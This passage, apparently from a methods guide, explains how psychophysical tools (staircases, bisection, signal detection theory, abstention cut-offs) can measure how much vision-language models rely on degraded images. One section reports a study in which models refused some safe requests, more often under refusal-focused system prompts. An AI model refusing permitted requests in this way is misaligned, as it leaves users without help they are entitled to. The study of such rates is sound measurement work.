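In a staircase, one careless error changes which trials come next, so it can distort the threshold estimate more than it would in a fixed grid. Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Psychophysics with children* by simulating an observer who judges which of two patterns of dots moves faster. The observer's true threshold was 0.97 degrees per second, and it answered at random on a set share of trials (the lapse rate), from 0 to 40%. They ran 2,000 simulations at each lapse rate for a two-down one-up staircase, a grid of five fixed speeds and QUEST.

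Lapses raised the estimated threshold under every method, but by very different amounts. With no lapses, QUEST's own final estimate, the peak of the distribution, was 0.19 degrees per second higher than the threshold from a psychometric function fitted afterwards to the same answers. With a lapse rate of 40%, it was 2.57 higher. For the staircase, the average of the reversals exceeded the fitted threshold by 0.06 and 0.56 respectively. The fitted thresholds were far more stable, rising by only 0.18 to 0.26 at a lapse rate of 25%.

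The advantage of fitting a curve remained when Manning and colleagues fixed the lapse rate at zero in the fit, and when they left out the easy trials meant to catch lapses. This is a good reason to use an adaptive procedure only to choose the levels, and to get the threshold from a curve fitted to all the answers.

Their highest lapse rates would be extreme for an adult, but the model in the blur example has a lapse rate of 27% by their definition. The comparison is inexact because their lapses fall on random trials, whereas a model may misread the same image every time.

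### The runaway staircase

A staircase can settle only if its target lies between the observer's accuracy with no evidence and their accuracy with perfect evidence. Human experiments usually meet this condition, because a person choosing between two options is right 50% of the time with no signal. But Lilljebjörn and colleagues point out that an earlier study of acceleration in a real car used a one-up one-down staircase on a two-option task, so its target was 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

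A model's prior can keep its accuracy above the staircase's target even when the image gives no evidence. Suppose a model gets 75% of the questions right from their wording alone, and a tester runs a two-down one-up staircase. Even when the image is blank, the model gives two correct answers in a row 56% of the time, so 56% of the staircase's moves are towards more blur. The staircase therefore drifts to the most blurred end of the scale and stays near it.

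The tester may not notice, because the staircase still produces reversals. The model gets some blank images wrong, the blur drops by a step or two, and then it increases again. If accuracy is flat at 75% over a long stretch of the scale, the staircase's average position is about three and a half steps short of the end, so adding five more levels of blur with the same accuracy would move the reported threshold by five steps.

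Priors this strong are common in the tests described earlier. The *ModaLens* model's 84.6% without the X-ray or the report is too high even for a four-down one-up staircase, which targets 84.1%.

The coarse content of an image can have a similar effect. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, with images reduced to as few as 5 pixels on the longer side. The median model kept at least 56% of its above-chance accuracy. The study did not test whether this accuracy came from the questions alone or from the remaining blobs of colour, but either way a staircase aimed at half of the above-chance accuracy would have reached the smallest image size without finding the threshold.

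Staircases can also require stimuli easier than any available. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on MicroVQA with intact images, so a two-down one-up staircase would repeatedly require images sharper than the originals. *Effect of an auditory static distractor* (2025), a study of moving sounds, discarded three staircases from one human participant because repeated errors had pushed the required speed below zero.

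A staircase can meet its stopping rule without settling at a stable level. In *The Influence of Interior Noise on Just-Noticeable Speed Differences* (2026), all 90 staircases at a reference speed of 40 km/h met the rule, but 10 had not settled. The better safeguard is to measure accuracy with intact images and with no images before starting, and to run the staircase only if the target accuracy is well inside that range.

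Balanced yes-or-no pairs also prevent the runaway, because their floor is fixed at 50%. But 70.7% accuracy on such pairs corresponds to a dependence of 41 points, so the staircase would settle at a level where the model still relies heavily on the image.

### Why trials near the floor are expensive

A dependence threshold lies where the curve is almost flat, so each answer collected near it provides little information about where the curve lies. In the blur example, one answer at 8 pixels carries about 6 times as much statistical information about the curve's location as one at 20 pixels, and about 34 times as much as one at 32 pixels.

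The same problem appears in a direct comparison with the baseline. A tester needs about 30 questions in each condition to show that 70% accuracy differs from a 45% baseline by two standard errors, but about 800 in each to show the same for 50% accuracy.

A staircase aimed at the dependence threshold itself therefore wanders away from it. In the example, the baseline plus 5 points happens to be 50%, which is exactly what a one-up one-down staircase targets. But even with no image at all, the staircase makes 45% of its moves in the wrong direction. On a scale from 1 to 64 pixels with a blank image at the end, it would spend just over half of its trials at 32 pixels or beyond, where the image adds less than 2 points. If the scale had no end, its average position would be above 200 pixels instead of 20.

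An adaptive procedure could instead put its trials near the middle of the curve, where they are informative, and extrapolate to the tail. But the threshold estimate would then depend heavily on the curve's assumed shape.

If the floor, top and slope were known, an ideal adaptive procedure would need about a quarter as many trials as an even grid of seven widths to locate the midpoint of the example curve. But the grid also measures the floor, the top and the tail, which a dependence test needs anyway. The grid was more reliable in Manning and colleagues' simulations without lapses, where 5.6% of the curves fitted to staircase data were unusable, compared with none of those fitted to grid data.

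The number of queries a procedure saves also depends on the observer. Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert (2018), in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, recommend simulating a procedure over the full range of thresholds and slopes the tester expects, because a procedure that works well for one psychometric curve may not work well for another.

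### What changes when the observer is a model

Psychologists developed adaptive procedures largely because people get tired. Rinderknecht and colleagues note that fixed-grid tests of joint position sense typically take about 45 minutes, while clinics need tests that take less than 15. Models don't get tired, and *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) reports 478,880 responses, including pilot runs.

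Each trial of a staircase can start only after the previous one finishes, while a tester can send all the queries of a grid at once. A grid of 15 blur widths and 500 questions takes 7,500 queries, but it may well finish sooner than one long staircase. In that case an adaptive procedure saves only money, which matters mainly for expensive models.

A person who sees the same faint light twice may give two different answers, and a staircase relies on this variation. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token, sending the same image again should return the same answer and so add no information. (Some services vary anyway, so this is worth checking.) The tester therefore has to use a new question for each trial, and the curve then describes how the breaking level varies across questions.

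If a tester can read a model's probabilities, one query can replace many. To estimate a yes rate of 60% with a standard error of 5 points, a tester must sample about 100 answers. If the model answers immediately, the probability of the word "yes" gives the same rate in a single pass. If the model writes other text first, that probability can differ from the sampled rate. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) gave six models arithmetic problems whose text and image supported different answers. The models gave the answer with the higher log-probability in 75.4% of 26,893 cases, which is too low to use the probabilities in place of the answers without checking.

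With deterministic answers, the tester can also find the breaking level of a single question by *bisection*, which halves the range of possible levels with each query. Suppose the levels run from 0 to 14 and the model is right at level 0. The tester tries level 7 and the model is right, so the switch must come later. The model is then wrong at 11, right at 9 and wrong at 10, so four queries place the switch between levels 9 and 10.

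*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used this method on a language model, though it varied the size of a reward instead of degrading evidence. The model chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and the study used up to 20 steps to find the later amount at which the choice changed. If the model still chose the immediate reward when the later one was 20 times as large, the study recorded "no boundary found". A dependence test should also be able to record that it found no threshold.

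Bisection only works if the answers switch from right to wrong once. Suppose the model is right at levels 0 to 3, wrong at 4 to 6, right again at 7 to 9, and wrong from 10 onwards. The same four queries return the same result, so the tester never learns that the model first failed at level 4. If the answers switch a few more times, the result depends mostly on which levels the search happened to try.

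Such reversals do occur. Saxena and colleagues found that corruption turned 1.1 to 1.8% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on MMBench from wrong to right. At low severity, it turned only 1.8% from right to wrong, so the two kinds of change were about equally common. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) read medical models' answers at all 15 levels and found that some oscillated. When extra queries are easy to run, reading every level is safer because it shows whether the answer switches only once, and it takes less than four times as many queries as bisection.

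### What researchers have tried so far

*Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) is still the clearest example of using a staircase on an artificial agent. It describes a simulated psychology laboratory, built inside a 3D game, where people and DeepMind's game-playing agents could take the same tests. The main agent tested was UNREAL, which learns by trial and error from rewards.

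Each trial came, with equal probability, from the current level of difficulty, the next harder one, or a random level no harder than the current one. The difficulty rose when the subject got at least 75% of the harder trials right, and fell when accuracy at the current level was below 50%. In one test, the subject reported which way the gap in a ring faced as the ring got smaller. UNREAL needed larger rings than a human observer did, even when both saw an image of only 84 by 84 pixels. In another test, both could detect a circular pattern of dots until random dots had reduced its coherence to about 0.5.

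Leibo and colleagues tested only one person, who was also an author. UNREAL was still learning the tasks while the staircase ran. It saw only the easiest trials until it had mastered them, so the staircase also served as its training curriculum. The study shows that a staircase can run on an agent, but not how many queries it saves with a model that has finished training.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an up-down staircase or QUEST run on a language or vision-language model. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used fixed contrasts, and *Which Source Wins?* used four fixed levels of damage.

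The nearest thing to an adaptive staircase is an ascending search. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, showed models an original image beside increasingly distorted copies and asked whether there was a noticeable difference. The threshold is the first distortion level at which the answer is yes and stays yes for the next two levels. They required three yes answers in a row because the models' answers were unstable.

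Requiring three yes answers in a row gives little protection against a model that answers yes too readily. In a preliminary experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a difference in 75% of the pairs with the mildest changes in contrast, which were too small for people to see. Ten of the other 15 models reported no differences in these pairs. Chen and colleagues describe Qwen's result as extremely high sensitivity, but a model that answered yes to 75% of pairs at random would pass the three-answer test at the first level 42% of the time. Testing Qwen on pairs of identical images would show whether it detects the changes or answers yes too readily.

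*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) chose the severity of damage in two stages. It first tried four severities on a pilot set of 200 questions and took the lowest one that reduced accuracy by 15 points. It then checked that severity on the full set, where 47 of the 57 combinations of model, benchmark and damage passed. The check was lenient, since a smaller loss also passed if 15 points was within the margin of error.

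A dependence test could use the same two stages. It would first run a coarse grid of queries to find where the curve levels off, then run a large second batch around that point. All the queries within a batch can run in parallel, and most of the total are used on the part of the curve that needs the most trials.

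## How can a tendency to say yes, or to abstain, be told apart from sensitivity?

A yes rate, such as Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 75% for barely distorted pairs, depends both on how much evidence the model gets from the pictures and on how much it needs before it answers yes. Signal detection theory estimates the two separately from the model's answers to pictures with and without a signal.

### Two distributions and a cut-off

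Suppose every X-ray gives a model some amount of evidence for a fracture, on a single scale. X-rays with a fracture give more evidence on average than those without, but the two ranges overlap. A hairline crack may give less evidence than a healthy bone with a blood vessel across it. The model answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off k.

The standard version of the theory assumes that the evidence in each group follows a bell curve, and that both curves have the same width. The unit of evidence is one standard deviation, and the average for healthy bones is 0. The average for fractures is then d′, the sensitivity. The hit rate H is the share of fracture images that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of healthy images that get one:

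F = Φ(−k)

H = Φ(d′ − k)

Φ is again the area under the bell curve, and z is its inverse, so z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes the cut-off:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between the two averages, which is d′/2:

c = k − d′/2 = −½(z(H) + z(F))

A positive c means the model leans towards no, and a negative c means it leans towards yes. The theory summarizes two observed rates and doesn't require the model to compute a number like c internally.

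### Three models at one blur width

Three invented models see the same blurred X-rays, half of which show a fracture.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Accuracy | Difference in yes rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0 | 84% | 68 points |
| Reluctant | 0.50 | 0.023 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 74% | 48 points |
| Indiscriminate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −1.6 | 50% | 0 |

A common rule puts the threshold where the observer says yes to half of the signals, as the contrast sensitivity study did. That rule uses only the hits, so it ranks the indiscriminate model best, even though that model's answers don't depend on the image. The reluctant model is exactly at the threshold by this rule, although it separates the two groups as well as the neutral model does. Accuracy and the difference in yes rates both put the indiscriminate model last, but they rank the reluctant model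 well below the neutral one.

The neutral and reluctant models lie on the same *ROC curve* (short for receiver operating characteristic), which shows every pair of rates that an observer can reach by moving the cut-off:

H = Φ(z(F) + d′)

With a d′ of 2, the curve passes through hit rates of 0.50, 0.84 and 0.977 at false-alarm rates of 0.023, 0.16 and 0.50, respectively. The area under the curve is Φ(d′/√2), or 92%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen fracture image gives more evidence of a fracture than a randomly chosen healthy one. For the indiscriminate model, the area is 50%.

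*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses d′ and c to score models on judging whether two photographs show the same individual animal. Its table for converting d′ to accuracy gives 69% for a d′ of 1 and 84% for a d′ of 2. These conversions hold only when c is zero, which is why the reluctant model scores 74%.

Rates of exactly 0 or 1 need a correction because their z-scores are infinite. The usual correction adds half a yes to the count and one trial to the total, so the rate for x yes answers in n trials becomes (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). The highest possible d′ then depends on the number of trials. A perfect score gives a d′ of 4.7 with 50 images per group and 6.2 with 500.

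This correction can also make a model appear sensitive when it is not. If a model says yes to all of 100 fracture images and all of 20 healthy ones, the corrected rates are 0.995 and 0.976, and d′ is 0.6. Using equal numbers of fracture and healthy images avoids the problem.

Pooling causes the opposite error. The animal study adds up the counts from all species and computes one d′. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 for each of two species, but a c of +1 for one and −1 for the other. The pooled hit and false-alarm rates are 0.74 and 0.26, which give a d′ of only 1.3. Computing d′ for each group of questions and then averaging is better wherever the criterion is likely to differ between groups.

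### Plotting d′ against blur

To find a threshold, the tester computes d′ at each blur width and looks for the width at which d′ falls below a tolerance. In the next example, d′ halves each time the blur doubles. The neutral and reluctant models have the same d′ at each width, but the neutral model's criterion stays at 0 and the reluctant model's at +1.

| Blur width | d′ | Neutral: yes with / without fracture | Reluctant: yes with / without fracture |
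|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 2 | 84% / 16% | 50% / 2% |
| 8 pixels | 1 | 69% / 31% | 31% / 7% |
| 16 pixels | 0.5 | 60% / 40% | 23% / 11% |
| 32 pixels | 0.25 | 55% / 45% | 19% / 13% |
| 64 pixels | 0.125 | 52% / 48% | 17% / 14% |

The 50% rule gives the reluctant model a threshold of 4 pixels. It gives the neutral model none, because that model's yes rate for fractures approaches 50% from above but never reaches it. A tolerance of 5 percentage points for the difference in yes rates gives thresholds of 64 pixels for the neutral model and 39 for the reluctant one. A tolerance of 0.125 for d′ gives a threshold of 64 pixels for both.

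A tester should report both thresholds, since the gap between them is the effect of the criterion. Beyond 39 pixels, the reluctant model's answers hardly depend on the image, which a hospital using those answers needs to know. Up to the d′ threshold of 64 pixels, the image still affects the model enough for a different cut-off, perhaps one set by a different prompt, to produce answers that depend on it.

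An extreme criterion also makes d′ harder to measure. To show that a d′ of 0.125 differs from zero by two standard errors, a tester needs about 800 images per group when c is 0, about 1,200 when it is 1, and about 3,900 when it is 2.

The criterion c is hard to interpret when image quality changes, because it can change even when the cut-off does not. Suppose the cut-off stays at k = 1 while blur removes the evidence from the fracture images. As d′ falls from 2 to 0, c rises from 0 to +1.

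Something similar probably happened when Lan and colleagues damaged the POPE pictures. Under heavy noise, LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes much less often for objects that were present, but about as often as before for absent ones. By the formulas above, its d′ fell from 3.2 to 1.6 and its c rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. Without the false-alarm rate, a reader could mistake the rise in c for growing caution, so any report should give the two together.

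### When one group varies more than the other

The assumption of equal widths is often doubtful. Some fractures are obvious and others are faint, so the evidence from fracture images may well vary more than that from images of healthy bone. Blur could increase this difference by erasing hairline cracks while leaving displaced bones visible.

If the widths differ, d′ changes with the cut-off. Suppose that the average for fractures is 2 and their curve is 1.67 times as wide as the curve for healthy bones. With cut-offs of 0, 1 and 2, the usual formula gives a d′ of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 for the same observer. Plotting z(H) against z(F) reveals the problem. The points form a straight line whose slope s is the width for healthy images divided by the width for fractures, here 0.6. A corrected measure uses this slope:

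d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s·z(F))

It gives 1.46 at all three cut-offs. Estimating the slope requires at least two points on the ROC curve, and a single pair of yes rates gives only one. The simplest way to get more points is to record a graded response, such as the model's log-odds for yes.

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) measured these slopes in three small language models that each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 answers. The evidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer, and a correct answer counted as the signal. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. In the two models with instruction training, it was mostly between 0.52 and 0.65, compared with about 0.8 in studies of human memory.

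These results concern how well a model's confidence tracks its own correctness, and the slopes may differ for images. The study's two ways of estimating the ratio of widths also disagreed. For the model without instruction training, the slopes at a temperature of 1 were below 1 on both question sets (0.78 and 0.84), but directly fitted curves gave ratios above 1 (1.17 and 1.38). Cacioli takes such gaps as a sign that the evidence doesn't quite follow a bell curve. The safest measure is therefore the area under an ROC curve built from graded responses, which assumes no particular shape.

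### Questions that limit the bias

The indiscriminate model only looks good if the test has no healthy X-rays. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) included similar signal-absent trials in a test of visual illusions, using altered pictures that look like a famous illusion but aren't one. The tested model claimed illusions in too many of the altered pictures. The study suggests that the training data contain many real illusions and almost no altered ones. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) notes that similar biases occur in a wide variety of yes-or-no tasks.

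Signal-absent trials also help evaluate attempts to fix the bias. *CAST* (2026) describes a way to make LLaVA-1.5-7B name fewer absent objects. On one part of POPE, with 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones, false alarms fell from 274 to 120, while misses rose from 140 to 223. The criterion c rose from −0.21 to +0.18, and sensitivity d′ rose from 2.23 to 2.45. The change in c alone would have reduced false alarms to about 147, so most of the reduction came from the model saying yes less often, though sensitivity probably improved a little too.

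The choice of absent objects also matters. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) found that models often said yes without an image, and generally said yes more often as POPE's questions got harder. The cut-off may have stayed the same, because more plausible absent objects give more evidence and so more of them pass it. In the *CAST* results before the fix, hits were almost the same for the two sets of questions (1,340 and 1,360), while false alarms rose from 197 with randomly chosen absent objects to 274 with common ones. A tester should therefore use the same pairs of images at every blur width.

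In a *forced choice* test, the tester shows both X-rays and asks which one has the fracture, so the model never answers yes or no. The neutral and reluctant models, which both have a d′ of 2, are correct on Φ(d′/√2), or 92%, of trials, while the indiscriminate model is correct on 50%. A model may still favour the first image, so the tester has to show each pair in both orders. The main drawback is that both images share a conversation, which sharply lowered one model's performance on *VisualFLIP*.

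A forced-choice result also depends on the wrong answers offered. In Cacioli's test, with four written answers per question, the two instruction-trained models got 97.5% and 94.5% right. The resulting sensitivities were higher than the confidence-based ones by an average of 1.9. Cacioli attributes the gap to scores close to the maximum. The wrong answers may also have been too easy to reject, because elsewhere in the study the models' probabilities separated correct answers well from random wrong ones but hardly at all from the models' own mistakes.

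A tester can also reverse the wording, asking "Is there a fracture?" in one call and "Is the bone intact?" in another. A model that says no to both may favour the word "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses reversed wording in FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about whether using a tool would be wise in a given situation. A humidifier helps a very dry room but harms a dangerously wet one, so knowing what a humidifier does is not enough to answer. A rule gives each question an evidence score from −3 to +3 for how much closer the tool would bring conditions to normal, and yes is correct when the score is positive.

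Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers of each of 44 open language models:

P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(score − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and the crossing point τ, where the curve reaches 50%, measures the criterion. Asking whether using the tool is a mistake reverses the meaning of "yes". A preference for the word "no" raises τ with the normal wording and lowers it with the reversed wording, so half the difference between the two values is the word preference. For Qwen3.5-9B, τ was +3.37 with the normal wording, of which 3.04 was word preference and 0.32 was actual reluctance to use the tool. Four of the 16 models that answered the reversed questions showed this pattern, while the other 12 remained reluctant after the correction.

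The order of the options can matter as much. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models, both before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Swapping the two options moved c by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16. Before that training, OLMo 2 preferred "AI" for 89% of short chat messages with one order and for none with the other. Rotating the options averages out such effects, and multiple-choice medical tests need the same precaution. The tester should still compute d′ separately for each order, because pooling the answers would mix two criteria.

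### Can the criterion move on its own?

Signal detection theory is useful for a threshold test only if a model's criterion can change without its sensitivity changing. FLIPACT gives the strongest evidence that it can. Within most model families, the slope, which reflects sensitivity, grew with size. In Qwen3, for example, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The crossing point, which reflects the criterion, did not depend on size in the same way. It was +2.18 for one release of Mistral Small and −1.10 for another, though both have 24 billion parameters.

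Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion deliberately. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its yes answers from its no answers, and shifted the activity along that direction (a technique called *steering*). Then they trained an unsteered copy to reproduce the steered answers.

| Model | Slope before | Slope after | Crossing point before | Crossing point after |
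|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 |

None of the changes in slope was statistically significant. For Qwen3-8B and Mistral-24B the data were too noisy to rule out a sizeable change, but a second check, on five other benchmarks, covered all four models. The area under the ROC curve stayed within 0.02 of its original value, while c always moved towards acting. As the theory predicts, accuracy rose where a model had initially been too reluctant to act, and mostly fell or stayed about the same where it had been too willing.

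The same experiment shows that a single d′ can mislead. On QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, Qwen3-8B's c moved by 2 and its d′ rose by 0.72, but the area under the curve fell slightly, by 0.012. The apparent gain in sensitivity came from the unequal widths of the two distributions, since the original model's z-plot had a slope of 1.42. A tester with only yes rates would have reported a large improvement.

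FLIPACT's crossing point, τ, is less suitable for a degradation test. The median yes rate was about 15% at every negative score and 40 to 52% at the others, so the models responded to whether the tool would make things worse but hardly to how much it would help. In nine of the 21 models with well-determined criteria, the fitted curve crosses 50% but the observed yes rate never reached it. τ also closely follows c divided by d′, so it would grow without limit as blur pushes d′ towards zero, even if c stayed the same.

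Ordinary instructions also move the criterion. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight types of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. A hit was refusing an unsafe request, and a false alarm was refusing a safe one. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that emphasized refusing and 0.55 under prompts that emphasized answering, and all 13 models had a lower c under the prompts that emphasized refusing. Making the prompts more specific lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed (2.36 and 2.41).

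The type of prompt did affect d′ a little. It accounted for 8% of the variation in d′ that other factors didn't explain, compared with 29% for c. The d′ was 2.46 with prompts that emphasized answering and 2.28 with prompts that told the model to ask for clarification. Some of this gap could come from the scoring, which counted replying to an unsafe request with a question as not refusing. The study included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it used only 28 to 30 requests for each, too few to show much about any one model.

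Laubrock tested a classic method from human experiments, telling the observer how common the signal is. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved c by an average of 1.19. But d′ also changed, by an average of 0.14 in no consistent direction, and statistically reliably in 28 of 72 comparisons. In 24 of the 72, c didn't move at all because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. In the 14 comparisons without such saturation, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three.

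The criterion often shifted by far more or far less than the stated shares justify. An ideal observer would change its log-odds by 2.77 between the two prompts. The models changed theirs by 0.18 to 1.40 before assistant training, and five of the six changed theirs by 3.67 to 10.93 afterwards. A passing remark that most patients in a test set have a fracture could therefore greatly change the yes rate.

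Temperature is a poor way to shift the criterion, c. Cacioli expected it to change c without changing sensitivity, but raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 also increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15. Accuracy fell, from 59% to 34% in one case, so the models hadn't become more knowledgeable. Higher temperatures change which answers a model gives and spread the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers further apart. A cautious system prompt had little effect on c and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25.

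These changes in d′ are small next to a value of 2, but the average change Laubrock found is about as large as a neutral model's entire d′ at a dependence threshold with a 5-point tolerance. Whether this matters depends on how a prompt changes d′. If the prompt lowers d′ by 9% at every blur width, about the largest gap between prompt types that Gupta and Tanwisuth found, the threshold in the blur example moves only from 64 to 58 pixels. If it subtracts 0.14 at every width, the threshold falls to about 30 pixels. None of these studies measured how prompts change d′ on nearly useless inputs.

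Criterion and sensitivity can therefore be separated only approximately, and the tester has to check the separation in each test. The tester should keep the prompt, temperature and reasoning setting the same at every blur width. Dong and colleagues found that turning reasoning on mostly raised the slope in models with up to 4 billion parameters and lowered the crossing point in several larger ones. The tester should then repeat the whole curve with a second prompt chosen to shift the criterion. If the two d′ thresholds agree within their margins of error, the criterion probably isn't responsible for the result. If they don't, the tester should report the range between them.

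In 23 of Laubrock's 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so its yes-or-no answers contained little information about sensitivity, although the log-odds still varied from text to text. Some sensitivities were also clearly negative. After assistant training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, which means that it favoured "AI" more strongly for articles that people had written. Bias can't produce that result, because it shifts the evidence for all texts equally. A model with a negative d′ is still using its input, but in the wrong direction, so the tester has to compare the absolute value of d′ with the tolerance.

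### Abstention as a second cut-off

A model may also answer that it can't tell. An observer with this option has two cut-offs. It says no below the lower one, yes above the upper one, and abstains in between. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) similarly distinguishes two possible causes of made-up answers, a lack of knowledge and too low a criterion for asserting something.

Suppose that d′ is 1 and the cut-offs lie one unit either side of the midpoint.

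| Answer | Fracture | No fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 31% | 7% |
| Can't tell | 62% | 62% |
| No | 7% | 31% |

If the tester drops the abstentions, 82% of the remaining answers are correct, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.85. If the same observer had to answer every question, it would get 69% right, with a d′ of 1. Dropping the abstentions leaves mostly easy images, so sensitivity seems almost twice as high as it is. The large gap between Qwen3-VL-32B's yes rates on noisy pictures has the same problem, because the rates left out the many questions it answered with "unknown". Its accuracy on those pictures made its sensitivity seem too low, because every "unknown" counted as an error.

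A better method is to keep every trial and score it in two ways. Counting abstentions as no gives hit and false-alarm rates of 31% and 7%, and counting them as yes gives 93% and 69%. Both give a d′ of 1, with c at +1 and −1, so they provide two points on the ROC curve. If the two values of d′ differ clearly, the evidence distributions may have unequal widths, or the abstentions may depend on something other than the evidence for a fracture. For example, a model could abstain whenever an image looks blurred, even if the fracture is still clear.

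A tester should therefore run each blur width twice, once with abstention allowed and once with a forced yes or no. Allowing abstention could hide remaining sensitivity. A model that declines every question beyond 16 pixels gives the same response to both groups, although its forced answers might still have a d′ of 0.5. The forced run, however, doesn't show whether the model would have declined, which matters just as much to anyone who relies on it. The instruction to answer may also change sensitivity, as Cacioli's cautious prompt did, so the tester should compare the forced d′ with the two values from the run that allowed abstention.

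With both runs, the tester can also compare the abstention rate with what the evidence justifies. As Cacioli points out, an abstention threshold is a criterion, and signal detection theory gives its best value once the sensitivity is known. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses four, and abstaining scores zero. An observer should then answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. If fractures and healthy bones are equally common, an ideal observer would answer about 67% of the questions at a d′ of 2, 22% at a d′ of 1, and practically none at a d′ of 0.125. A model that is free to abstain but still answers most questions at that blur width has a criterion far too low for this scoring.

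## Does reliance on evidence fade gradually or switch off?

A dependence threshold varies with the tester's tolerance, but the word "threshold" suggests a point at which the model stops using the image entirely. The US National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias*, a guide to measuring human vision, distinguishes these two meanings. An empirical threshold is the stimulus strength at which an observer reaches a chosen level of performance, such as 75% correct. A theoretical threshold is a strength below which the stimulus has no effect.

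A tester can measure an empirical threshold even if no theoretical one exists. But if reliance fades slowly, the threshold depends heavily on the tolerance, as in the earlier blur example. If reliance switches off, the tolerance hardly matters, because any small tolerance gives nearly the same blur width.

### Two theories of a faint signal

Until the 1950s, most psychophysicists assumed that theoretical thresholds exist. In their *high-threshold model*, a faint light either crosses the threshold, so that the observer detects it, or leaves no trace, so that the observer has to guess. Darkness never crosses the threshold, so every false alarm is a guess. If the light crosses on a share p of trials, and the observer guesses yes on a share F of the others, the hit rate is

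H = p + (1 − p)F

Signal detection theory has no such boundary. A faint light shifts the evidence slightly on every trial, and noise alone sometimes produces strong evidence. For blurred X-rays, the high-threshold model predicts that an AI model reads some of them and guesses on the rest, while signal detection theory predicts that it gets a little evidence from each one.

The formula above predicts a straight ROC curve, whereas signal detection theory predicts a bowed one. Data from human observers usually give a bowed curve, and according to *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* (Morales, Chiang and Lau, 2015), this is what really convinced psychophysicists.

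The straight line also leads to wrong thresholds. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 1. With 5% false alarms the hit rate is 26%, and with 30% false alarms it is 68%. Solving the formula for p gives 22% in the first case and 55% in the second, although sensitivity is the same. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* found this problem in mice. Even after a correction for guessing, thresholds were lower where false alarms were more common, with a correlation of −0.88.

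Morales and colleagues add an objection based on confident errors. In an experiment they discuss, people said which quarter of a display contained a target and whether they had seen it. If only a real target could cross the threshold, nobody would report seeing the target and still choose the wrong quarter. But people made such errors at rates of 11% with short exposures and 3.9% with longer ones, too often to be lapses of attention.

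The dispute is less settled in memory research. *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* (2021) found that all-or-none states explained people's answers better than a continuous signal did. It also notes that a continuous signal could underlie those states if the task forces people to divide the signal up. In *Benefits of multinomial processing tree models with discrete and continuous variables* (2024), only 23 of 47 people consistently fitted the same type of model.

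ROC curves can also fail to distinguish gradual models from threshold models. *Using a multinomial tree model for detecting mixtures in perceptual detection* (2014) warns that a few points on a curve are rarely enough to separate the two kinds of model statistically. In *Spatial Memory Activity Distributions Indicate the Hippocampus Operates in a Continuous Manner* (2016), the curves were inconclusive, but people made more high-confidence errors than a threshold model predicts.

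A tester who can read an AI model's log-odds can look at their distribution directly. If the model gets evidence from some blurred X-rays and none from the others, the log-odds should form separate clusters, one around the value for an image with no evidence. If it gets a little evidence from each, the whole distribution should shift toward that value.

A neural network is unlikely to have a theoretical threshold in the strict sense. It computes its log-odds by arithmetic on the pixel values, so almost any difference between two images will change the log-odds slightly. The effect is guaranteed to be exactly zero only when blur and rounding have made the two images identical. The practical question is how quickly the effect becomes too small to matter.

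### Adding up text and image

Psychologists once explained conflicts between the senses by saying that one sense dominates another. On this view, a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy because people trust their eyes over their ears. Later experiments showed that degrading what people see can change which sense dominates. *Bayesian cue combination* explains this change without a dominant sense, because the observer combines evidence from all the sources and gives less weight to the less reliable ones.

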